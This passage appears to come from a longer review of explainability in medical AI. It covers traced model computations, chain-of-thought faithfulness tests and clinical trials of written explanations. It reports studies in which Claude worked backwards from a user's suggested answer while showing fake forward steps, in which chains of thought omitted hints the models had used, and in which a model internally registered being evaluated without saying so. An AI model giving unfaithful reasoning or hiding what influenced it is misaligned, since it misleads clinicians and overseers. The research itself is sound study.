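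The interventions are coarser than the graphs they test. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, at the layer where the effect was largest. Across many pairs of features, the influence predicted by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the earlier feature. But when the researchers made the same change in the replacement model and the original model, the results diverged more with each layer.

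A traced graph is still a post-hoc explanation, based on an approximation of the model. It differs from LIME or a heat map in degree, because it describes intermediate steps as well as inputs. It also differs in how researchers test it, because they can use each step to predict what will happen when they change the original network. Some interventions don't require looking inside the model. DeGrave and colleagues gained similar support for their heat maps by swapping the side markers on X-rays. A trained reader usually needs one or two hours to understand a traced graph, and more to check it, so no clinician could use one while deciding what to do for a patient.

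### A traced diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues also traced some medical answers. In one vignette, a woman 30 weeks pregnant had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which one other symptom to check for. It chose visual disturbances and then wrote that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure.

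Here the written reason broadly matched the trace. Features for the pregnancy and the blood pressure, and more weakly those for the other findings, activated features for preeclampsia, although the vignette did not contain the word. The preeclampsia features activated features for visual problems and for protein in the urine, another sign of the condition. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders were active at the same time. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a bile-duct or gallbladder disorder. So the diagnosis Claude named had influenced its answer.

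The match between rationale and trace was less clear for a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. Claude chose to ask about chest pain. It gave possible heart failure as a reason, but added that chest pain would raise suspicion of something more acute and life-threatening, such as a heart attack. In the trace, the heart-failure features received input from the swelling and breathlessness, as they should. The features for acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, received only weak input from any of the listed symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the network had compared the two diagnoses or whether the danger had affected its choice, although a clinician would have found this rationale as convincing as the previous one.

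Lindsey and colleagues present these textbook cases as a proof of concept that does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also a general-purpose model. To get the same evidence about a specialised clinical model, researchers would need access to its weights and activations and a new set of features trained for it, which is expensive. LIME and SHAP can be used without that access or training.

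### When the reasons come before the answer

Claude explained its addition after giving the answer. When a model writes a chain of thought first, the network takes that text as input when it produces the answer. The text can therefore be part of the computation, so it is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples in which Claude wrote out its working.

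| Task | What the text presented | What the trace showed |
|---|---|---|
| Find the square root of 0.64 | A calculation based on the square root of 64 | The same calculation |
| Find the cosine of 23,423 | A result from a calculator | No calculation, and apparently a guess |
| Find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, after the user suggests that the answer is 4 | A cosine of 0.8 | 4 divided by 5 |

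In the last example, Claude had no calculator and worked backwards from the user's answer to a cosine that would produce it. Its written steps go from the cosine to the answer, and 0.8 times 5 is 4, so a reader who checked only the multiplication would find no error.

The researchers confirmed the backward reasoning by suppressing the features for 4 and 5, which moved the response away from 0.8. When they changed the answer the user suggested, the cosine working changed to reach the new answer, while the square-root working still reached the correct one. These examples were artificial, and the researchers had a good idea of what they would find. Their graphs also could not show why the network used the suggestion, because that depends on attention.

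### Does the text admit the hint?

Researchers can test any model this way, on thousands of questions, because they can change the suggested answer without looking inside the network. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

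*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested how often the chains of thought of two reasoning models mentioned a hint that the model had used. Averaged over several kinds of hint, the chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used it, and in 39% of the cases where DeepSeek R1 had.

These percentages show that a chain of thought's failure to mention an influence is poor evidence that the influence was absent. They don't show that most chains of thought are false, because they cover only the questions where the hint changed the answer. For example, if a hint changes the answer to 200 of 1,000 questions and the chain of thought mentions it in 50 of those cases, the rate is 25%, but the test doesn't measure whether the chain of thought was faithful for the other 800 questions.

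Rates also vary with the model and the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though the comparison used only one type of hint. Other researchers edit the chain of thought by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or rewording it. If inserting a serious mistake doesn't change the answer, the model probably did not depend on the written reasoning. According to *Lie to Me*, such studies show that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and type of reasoning, so a rate measured on general exam questions may not hold for diagnosis.

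*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the test's central assumption, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns that a model may mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning, so finding the hint in the text can mislead too. Its experiments used three fairly small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) and a hint that attributed a randomly chosen option, right or wrong, to a Stanford professor.

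Suppose a junior doctor's note suggests pneumonia, and a language model that reads the chart then diagnoses pneumonia, citing fever, cough and a raised white-cell count. If the note directed the model to those findings and they produced the diagnosis, the explanation is accurate but incomplete. If the model instead took the diagnosis from the note and collected findings to fit it, as Claude did with the cosine, the explanation misrepresents how the model reached its answer. A hint test would count both explanations as unfaithful.

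The omission matters to the doctor in charge either way, because the text reads like an independent second opinion when it partly repeats the junior doctor's. The toy sepsis network that responded to the timing of a lactate test created the same problem. I think the critics are right that hint tests measure disclosure better than they measure faithfulness, but a clinician needs disclosure to judge how much weight to give the model's agreement with the junior doctor.

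The text that users see may also reflect the model's computation less closely than the text in these tests. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that users often see only a summary of the chain of thought, sometimes written by a smaller model. The summary can leave out a hint that the full text mentioned.

### Newer models and newer tools

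The models in the 2025 hint tests are several generations old, and there is little reason to assume newer ones reveal more. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that an observer is less able to detect problems by reading it. Monitorability is different from the rate at which a model mentions hints, so these findings don't provide newer values for the 25% and 39%. They suggest that a chain of thought can become less informative as a model becomes more capable, because the model no longer needs to write the steps down.

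This is one reason Lindsey gives for the Anthropic team's move away from trying to explain networks fully. The team now concentrates on detecting problems that models do not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change by December 2025, when it described its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Because two of the leading groups no longer treat a complete account of a model's mechanism as their main goal, a hospital should not plan on having such an account soon.

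One of the newer tools turns internal activity directly into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One receives an activation h, the list of numbers at some point in the network, and describes it in words. The other receives only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training reduces the difference between

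h and R(V(h))

where V turns the activation into words and R turns the words back into an activation. A description that omits important information makes the recovery worse, so the descriptions should become more informative, and in tests on three Claude models they did. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being evaluated although its text did not mention this.

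In principle, a tool like this could show that a diagnosis came from the junior doctor's note. But its output is another written explanation, and its training does not directly reward faithfulness. A description could help recover the numbers and still contain a plausible detail that the network never represented. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt.

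Other researchers doubt that the field needed a replacement network. Cammarata attributes the apparent mixing of concepts in single units largely to older designs. The image model InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable units in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of that layer's units were easy to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make a related case for language models in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They find that the models' units can be described concisely and that the units' activity can be predicted. Both works come from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools.

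In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested how useful such units are in openly available language models. They selected units by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These units detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Changing the units' activity steered the models about as well as trained methods did. If these results extend to medical models, researchers could trace a prediction through the network's own units, and the objection that they are explaining an imitation of the network would be much weaker. They would still have to explain how attention combines information from different parts of a patient's record.

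### Reasons that a clinician can check

A rationale can be useful even if it is unfaithful, because a doctor can judge it as an argument for the answer, just as they would judge an argument from a colleague or a textbook. Claude did not use the schoolbook method to add 36 and 59, but anyone who follows that method will confirm that the answer is 95. Similarly, a doctor can check that the pregnant woman's blood pressure is 162/98 and that visual disturbances are a warning sign of severe preeclampsia, however the model reached its answer.

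This defence works best when the facts are in the record and together are enough to support the conclusion. It fails in the cosine example, where the doctor could confirm the multiplication by 5 but the answer depended on the cosine, the one step that needed an independent check. A medical rationale may also list five true findings that favour pneumonia and leave out the one that points to a blood clot in the lung. Checking the list would not reveal the omission, so the doctor would have to search the chart for evidence against the diagnosis.

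True statements about one patient don't show how the model will behave with the next. If the model copies diagnoses from earlier notes, its rationales may all pass a fact check until one of those notes is wrong. A developer could test for this by changing only the diagnosis in the note and seeing whether the model's answer changes. The doctor has only the rationale and the chart, and the rationale's benefit depends on whether the doctor compares the two.

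## Written explanations in skin and radiology diagnosis

Busy doctors may not check a model's written reasons, and patients reading them at home may not know how to. Several experiments have compared diagnoses with and without written reasons, and their main results conflict. In one, the reasons made lay people more dependent on the AI and did little for doctors. In another, radiologists did best when they had written reasons.

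### Four displays for one prediction

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested lay people and doctors with the same four displays. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) quotes figures from that version, and they match those in the preprint.

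The 623 lay participants looked at photographs of moles and decided whether each was a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of looking at photographs of various skin diseases and typing in their three most likely diagnoses, with no list of options. Everyone judged 12 images, which the researchers chose so that the AI was right on 10 for each lay participant and on an average of 9.5 for each physician.

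Each participant saw one of these displays:

- the prediction and the model's confidence (the bare prediction)
- the prediction and a Grad-CAM heat map
- the prediction and three similar images with the same diagnosis
- the prediction and a few written reasons

Xu and colleagues sent the photograph and the first model's diagnosis to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, and asked it to explain that diagnosis, whether or not it was correct. GPT-4V had no access to the first model's computation, so its explanations were not based on how that model had reached its answer. They told it to list only criteria it was certain of and to add nothing else, which they acknowledge may have made the tone more confident. Readers therefore got a short argument for the diagnosis, with no mention of anything that counted against it.

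In one case the AI misclassified an abnormal but harmless mole as a melanoma. The written explanation listed the mole's mismatched halves, colour and border. Xu and colleagues report that the explanations rarely included made-up signs. More often they listed signs of melanoma that were only partly present or hard to see, so a lay person who checked the photograph could easily find something that seemed to fit.

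### Gains and losses for lay people

Without AI, the lay participants were right 69.7% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each display added or took away.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

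The displays that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Compared with the bare prediction, written reasons added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away 6.5 when it was wrong. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.18 and p = 0.11), but Xu and colleagues found that the text significantly widened the gap between the two cases (p = 0.03). There is therefore better evidence that the text made people more dependent on the AI being right than that it helped when the AI was right or did harm when it was wrong.

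Whether the text is worth adding depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the share of right predictions, and these effects stay the same at other levels of accuracy, the advantage of text over the bare prediction is

4.8p − 6.5(1 − p)

The advantage is zero when p = 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5), or about 57.5%. Above that, people would do better with the text, and below it with the bare prediction. At the experiment's 83.3%, the formula gives 2.9 points, which matches the difference between 7.7 and 4.8 in the table.

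By the same method, the AI must be more than 62.9% accurate for its bare prediction to be better than no AI, and more than 61.2% accurate for its prediction with written reasons. At 57.5%, where the two displays are equal, both leave people about 1.3 points less accurate than they would be on their own. On these figures, any AI accurate enough to be worth showing to lay people would raise their total accuracy more with written reasons than without.

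However, total accuracy treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. Averaged over the four displays, AI mainly prevented false alarms. It raised accuracy by 11.1 points on harmless moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, which could be chance. A designer might also decide that errors caused by wrong advice matter more than errors that right advice prevents. The break-even point rises to 80% if they are weighted three times as heavily and to 84% if they are weighted four times as heavily. With the fourfold weighting, the bare prediction would have been the better choice in this experiment.

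The break-even figure is also imprecise. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, Xu and colleagues estimate that the effect of text was between a loss of 2.4 points and a gain of 12.6 when the AI was right, and between a loss of 13.7 and a gain of 1.3 when it was wrong. The effects might also change with a weaker model, because people who often caught its mistakes would probably follow it less.

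Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative the explanations were. When the AI was right, text with low ratings still raised lay people's accuracy by about 12 points more than low-rated heat maps and 9 points more than low-rated sets of similar images. When the AI was wrong, text with high ratings did about 12 points more damage than highly rated heat maps. Lay people thus benefited from weak text when it supported a right answer, and good ratings from experts did not make the text safe when it supported a wrong one. (DHInsights describes the weak explanations as intentionally poor, but they were simply what GPT-4V produced at the first attempt.)

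Xu and colleagues suggest that text is persuasive because it gives readers a complete story, whereas they have to interpret a heat map or compare similar images themselves. Naming an "irregular border" may also lead a reader to see one. The experiment did not test this, but researchers could by asking people to describe the mole's border before and after reading the text.

### Physicians with little to lose

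By contrast, the physicians working alone put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time and included it among their three diagnoses 16.1% of the time. AI greatly improved both figures with every display.

| Display | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written reasons | +17.7 | +36.9 |

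Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best when they saw only the prediction. That is true of their first diagnosis, but physicians who saw heat maps gained most when all three diagnoses are counted. Written explanations came last on both measures. The 8.1-point gap between written explanations and the prediction alone could still be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 20.7 points worse with written explanations to 4.4 points better.

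The more important claim, that physicians resisted wrong advice, has limited support. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by no more than about two percentage points with any display. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a firewall. But physicians who are right 11.5% of the time can lose at most 11.5 points, and probably less on images hard enough for the AI to get wrong.

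Even if the physicians were exactly as easy to mislead as the lay people, the analysis would not have detected it. When written reasons accompanied a wrong prediction, lay people's accuracy fell 21.1 points from about 70%, a loss of roughly three in ten of their right answers. The same proportional loss would lower the physicians' 11.5% accuracy by about 3.5 points. Across all the physicians who saw each display, there were at most about 95 wrong predictions, so the loss would be three or four right answers.

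Accuracy also doesn't measure the kind of overreliance most likely in this group. Suppose a photograph shows Lyme disease, the physician first thinks it is ringworm and the AI's diagnosis is psoriasis. A physician who switches to psoriasis has followed wrong advice, but accuracy stays the same because both answers are wrong. Counting how often the physicians' final answers matched the AI's wrong ones would reveal this overreliance.

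Physicians may still have used skill in judging the AI's suggestions. Their accuracy gained much more when the AI was right than when it was wrong, and recognising a disease that someone else names is easier than thinking of it unprompted. A physician might accept "pityriasis rosea" because the rash fits, and reject a wrong suggestion because it does not. But a physician who copied every prediction would also gain accuracy when the AI was right and lose almost none when it was wrong, so the accuracy figures can't show whether physicians judged the suggestions or copied them.

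Xu and colleagues tried to separate expertise from task difficulty by giving the same cases to 320 medical students. They called participants deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. Participants who knew more about skin disease were less often deferential.

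Under this definition, a lack of knowledge can look like deference. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would miss two hard cases in a row about 78% of the time, and so would usually show no independence from the AI. A lay person who was right 70% of the time would miss both only 9% of the time. Students who know less than physicians would look more deferential even if they relied on the AI no more. For the same reason, it is unsurprising that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice. Xu and colleagues interpret this result as a sign that those who most need help are the easiest to mislead.

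With written reasons, the more confident physicians also tended to be the more accurate ones (a correlation of 0.49, against 0.08 without AI). This is an apparent benefit, because a physician whose confidence tracks accuracy knows better when to refer a patient to a specialist. Judging by its p-value, though, the 0.49 correlation comes from only about 26 physicians. Written reasons also raised physicians' average confidence by 3.5 points, slightly more than any other display, but improved their accuracy the least.

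### Who decides first

Xu and colleagues also varied the order of decisions. Half of the participants gave their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's output and could revise. The other half saw the AI's output with the image from the start. The software then hid the output and prompted them to reconsider, so that both groups made two decisions about each image.

Final accuracy differed little between the two orders, by 0.5 points for lay people and 2.0 for physicians, and either difference could be chance. The share of deferential participants was higher when the AI went first, but the average increase among lay people, 8.4 percentage points, was not significant. The largest increase among physicians, 19 points, came with written reasons. That amounts to about four people, because the researchers had divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of display and order, with about 19 in each.

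Other research suggests that showing suggestions first can help. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis and made little difference afterwards. The two findings are compatible if early suggestions have more influence. They would then help more when right and do more harm when wrong, so their overall effect would depend on the model's accuracy.

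According to Zewe, it might work better if users had to commit to a hypothesis before the AI suggested other conditions to consider. If final accuracy is the same in either order, the main drawback would be the extra time. However, the interval for physicians is wide enough to allow a real difference of several points.

### Radiologists with step-by-step text

Spitzer and colleagues obtained the best result for written explanations. They gave 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years in medicine, 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a short history and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. A control group had no AI. The other three groups saw different outputs from GPT-4:

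- a short answer, with little or no explanation
- a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a reason for each
- step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis

| | Short answer | List of five | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in the group | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Average length of the output (words) | 63 | 209 | 189 |
| Cases in which GPT-4 was right | 75% | 65% (first on the list), 80% (anywhere on it) | 80% |
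| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (points) | +5.0 | +2.5 | +12.2 |
| 95% interval | −1.8 to 11.8 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 5.3 to 19.2 |

The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did 7.2 points better than those who saw the short answer (interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points better than those who saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors in the AI's advice.

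But the outputs differed in their diagnoses as well as their explanations. One patient had a melanoma inside the eye that had spread to the liver and bones. The step-by-step output gave this diagnosis. The short answer gave metastatic cancer, possibly from a melanoma in the eye. The list of five put metastatic carcinoma first and did not include melanoma. In this case, a radiologist who saw the step-by-step output got a better answer as well as a fuller explanation.

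GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 15 with the short answer. The difference of one case is 5% of the test. The radiologists followed right answers about 90% of the time, so one more right answer could raise their accuracy by as much as 4.5 points if none of them would have found the diagnosis otherwise. That is more than half of the 7.2-point advantage.

Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. When they adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, step-by-step reasoning still did significantly better than the short answer (p = 0.016). When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the advantage was no longer significant. The sentence reporting those results is garbled, but accuracy appears to have been 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning,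 89.6% with the short answer and 77.6% without AI.

The format could still matter despite the result of this second check. The percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, which must have been fairly easy, since radiologists without AI got more than three-quarters of them right. As Spitzer and colleagues point out, the check also excludes cases in which AI support could have made more difference. A real effect of about four points could fail to reach significance with so few cases. The first check keeps all the cases, but it has to separate the effect of the format from the peculiarities of the few cases where the answers differed. The main comparison was also somewhat fragile, because the advantage over the short answer was not significant at the usual threshold after adjustment for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics.

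The claim about catching errors is easier to assess from how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's.

| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Short answer | List of five | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

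When the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the short answer 30.6% of the time and the step-by-step reasoning 30.4% of the time. They also followed the two formats equally often when the diagnosis was right and the explanation sound. The formats differed only when a right diagnosis came with a faulty explanation, in which case radiologists followed the diagnosis more often in the step-by-step version. If they had been using the reasoning to find errors, one would expect faulty reasoning to put them off. The comparison is rough, because each figure rests on few cases and the cases differ between formats, but it gives no evidence that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists reject wrong diagnoses they would have accepted from a short answer.

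The conclusion has better support if the comparison is with the list of five diagnoses. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, even though the right one was second on the list in three of those seven cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options make a list seem complete, so doctors stop looking for alternatives. The list had slightly more words than the step-by-step reasoning and gave a reason for every option, so the amount of explanation cannot account for the difference. Radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful.

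These figures also count against the idea that expertise generally protects doctors from bad advice. The radiologists were working in their own specialty, yet most of those who saw the list gave its incorrect first choice as their diagnosis. Some would have made the same mistake without the list, but the number is unknown because there is no record of their diagnoses before they saw it.

### Reasons in dermatologists' own terms

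A third approach limits the explanation to signs that specialists already use. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) trained a model on explanations that dermatologists had written for images of moles. The model names the features that suggest melanoma or a harmless mole and outlines them on the image. A heat map shows where a model responded but not what it responded to, and Chanda and colleagues intended their method to fill that gap.

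The model's explanations agreed closely with those of dermatologists, which is evidence that they are plausible. Compared with the prediction alone, the explanations also significantly increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system. Accuracy was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant, so there is no clear evidence that the increase in confidence was justified.

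In the follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Each dermatologist judged only 16 images, so the gain is about one more right answer for every two dermatologists. Accuracy rose by a significant 3.2 points among those who took part through a webcam, and by a non-significant 2.3 points among the 25 who wore an eye-tracking device. A similar effect would be harder to detect in the eye-tracking group because it was smaller.

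The follow-up used a more accurate model (86.5% on test images, against 81% in the first study). It showed only the explanation in which the model was most confident, whereas the first study showed all of them, including doubtful ones. It also no longer asked dermatologists to rate their confidence and trust, only to make a diagnosis. Because these changes were made together, any of them could explain why accuracy improved more clearly. Without the ratings, the follow-up cannot show whether the dermatologists whose accuracy improved were also the ones whose confidence rose.

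The dermatologists always saw the prediction alone first. At least two weeks later, they saw the same 16 images in the same order with explanations. The researchers cite studies in which doctors had trouble recognising medical images they had seen before, so memory may not have mattered much. But practice could still account for some of the gain, as it could in the insulin and fetal-age studies.

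Eye tracking showed that dermatologists looked longer at a case when they disagreed with the model. Their eyes settled on 38% more points than in cases of agreement when they saw only the prediction, and on 36% more when they also saw an explanation. Explanations thus gave them more to look at in general, but did not make them inspect disagreements more closely relative to other cases. In the eye-tracking data, agreement with the model rose from 85.5% without explanations to 87.4% with them. Since the model was probably more accurate than the average dermatologist, part of the improvement may come from following it more often.

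The network produced the diagnosis and the list of features as separate outputs, so the explanation was not a step in reaching the diagnosis. A dermatologist can still check whether the outlined feature is there.

### Why the studies disagree

The main results conflict less than they seem to. The table shows how much users' accuracy changed when a prediction came with a fuller explanation rather than little or no explanation. The intervals for lay people and dermatologists are calculated from the reported p-values.

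| Users and task | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people, moles (Xu) | +2.9 | −0.6 to 6.4 |
| Physicians, skin diseases (Xu) | −8.1 | −20.7 to 4.4 |
| Radiologists, scans (Spitzer, step-by-step) | +7.2 | 0.3 to 14.2 |
| Dermatologists, moles (2025 follow-up) | +2.8 | 0.6 to 5.0 |

A true benefit of about three points would fit all four intervals, so the studies do not prove that written explanations help one kind of user and harm another. Still, the benefit is unlikely to be the same in such different situations.

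The users differed in how well they could check what they read. Dermatologists know what an irregular pigment network looks like, and radiologists can compare a description of a scan with the scan. Most lay people had only just learned the signs of melanoma from a short tutorial. The primary care physicians were experts in medicine but not in this task, and they seldom found the right diagnosis on their own. Xu and colleagues suggest that lay people build a belief from the explanation, while clinicians test it against their knowledge. This may be right, but their physicians are a poor test of it, and dermatologists working on the same photographs would be a better one.

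The explanations were also produced differently. GPT-4V had to write a justification for a diagnosis that another model had already chosen, and could not change that diagnosis. In the radiology study, GPT-4 generated its reasons and diagnosis together, and asking for more reasoning changed some of the diagnoses. A hospital that asked its model to reason step by step would get both the changed diagnoses and the written reasons, so the 12.2-point improvement is a fair estimate of what the two might achieve together in similar vignettes, but a poor estimate of what radiologists gain from reading the reasons. To measure that gain, researchers could generate the step-by-step answers once, then give one group the full text and another only the final diagnosis from the same text.

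The comparison displays also varied. In Xu and colleagues' study, the prediction shown without an explanation came with a confidence figure, which may have helped users decide when to follow it. Spitzer and colleagues' short answer averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief reason, so their study compared more text with less text.

Both language models date from 2023, and current ones are far more accurate. By the break-even calculation, greater accuracy favours written reasons because users get fewer wrong answers, but it doesn't help a user who does get one. When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell more with the text than without it, and radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with a short answer or with step-by-step reasoning. The physicians' accuracy was too low to show an effect, and the dermatologists' improvement is an average over right and wrong predictions.

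## Whether tested performance can replace explanation

Explanations have so far done little to help people reject wrong advice. A hospital could use a model without them because tests show that it works, much as doctors use drugs. Several philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists recommend roughly this. Their critics reply that test results describe a model's record over many patients, but doctors and patients need reasons for a decision about one patient.

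### The comparison with drugs

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't certain how lithium steadies mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex London used such cases to argue that doctors don't need to know how an AI system works either. In Lack and colleagues' account of the argument, doctors give a drug because clinical studies show what it does for a certain group of patients in certain circumstances, and similar studies can justify using a model. Later criticisms of post-hoc explanations add to this case.

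1. Doctors may use a treatment whose mechanism nobody knows if good trials show that it helps patients like theirs.
2. A deep model resembles such a treatment, because researchers can measure its accuracy and its effect on patients without knowing its mechanism.
3. Post-hoc explanations do not reveal the mechanism, and they can mislead.
4. Requiring explanations has a cost, because some of the most accurate models are hard to explain.
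5. Hospitals and regulators should therefore ask for trials and not insist on explanations.

The history of breast surgery shows that a plausible explanation cannot replace a trial. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of trials showed that this was false. But the argument for relying on tested performance alone has to establish that a trial can replace an explanation, and that does not follow from this example.

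In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues set out much of the case against post-hoc explanations. They argue that these explanations give users "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the model works. The explanations can also hinder an investigation into a mistake, because they only approximate the calculation that produced it. Rudin makes a similar objection and concludes that developers should build readable models. Babic and colleagues would let hospitals use an unreadable model if it is more accurate, and would put more weight on trials of how it performs with its intended users.

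They make an exception for rationing. If a model's estimate of kidney damage determines who gets one of a few dialysis machines, fairness may require rules that everyone can read in advance, even if those rules are somewhat less accurate.

How much a requirement for explanations would reduce accuracy depends on its wording. Adding SHAP scores to a finished network does not change its predictions. The loss of accuracy that Babic and colleagues fear would occur if regulators approved only models that a simple explanation can approximate closely, because this could exclude the best models for images or genetic data.

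Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, also recommend validation over explanations of individual decisions. They ask developers to test a system on as many different populations as possible, and to show that it improves patient outcomes without disproportionately affecting marginalised groups. They do not want to abolish explanations, and in a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using them to audit models for flaws and biases. The dispute is therefore mainly about what clinicians should see when they treat a patient.

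Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this position the Validation View and defends a rival, the Explanation View, which holds that clinicians are justified in using a black-box output only if they are offered a post-hoc explanation of why the model produced it. To the objection that such explanations give only ersatz understanding, Holm replies that the ideal gas law simplifies how real gases behave but still helps people understand them. An approximate account of a network might also help people understand the network.

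Physicists know under what conditions the gas law fails, but a nurse reading a post-hoc list of top reasons does not know whether the approximation holds for this patient. Holm accepts that explanation methods still have to meet the standard of tested scientific models, so Holm is defending what these methods might become.

### A validated model and one patient

Even a thoroughly validated model makes mistakes, and a clinician has to decide whether a given prediction is one of them. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) gives this as a medical reason for wanting explanations as well as validation.

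Suppose a model is right for 90% of 1,000 patients. It could be right for 95% of 900 patients and for only 45% of the other 100, who might share a rare condition. The overall figure would badly mislead a doctor treating one of those 100. Researchers can detect this by testing the group separately, but they cannot test every combination of age, illness and treatment. Even in a well-tested group, the accuracy figure does not show which predictions are wrong.

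An explanation can help here if it tends to look odd when the prediction is wrong. The table shows two invented scenarios for the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom receive a wrong prediction.

| How often the explanation looks odd | Predictions that are wrong when it looks odd | Predictions that are wrong when it looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of wrong predictions, 10% of right ones | 60 of 150 (40%) | 40 of 850 (5%) |
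| 30% of wrong predictions, 30% of right ones | 30 of 300 (10%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |

In the top row, a prediction with an odd explanation is four times as likely to be wrong, so it is worth checking. In the bottom row, clinicians learn nothing from the explanation beyond the overall error rate, however detailed it is. The appeal to the individual patient therefore rests on a claim that researchers can test. Even when odd explanations do signal errors, they help only if clinicians act on them. In the Michigan trial, the biased models' heat maps highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, yet clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9 points.

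Amann and colleagues expect explanations to expose mainly systematic errors, such as those on kinds of patient missing from the training data. They concede that random errors are much harder to spot and that doctors rarely have time to analyse why they disagree with a model. They also point out that doctors know in general how a laboratory test works but cannot explain an individual result. Requiring an explanation for every prediction would therefore hold AI to a higher standard than a blood test. That might be reasonable, since AI errors can be stranger than laboratory errors, but only if the explanations help clinicians catch them.

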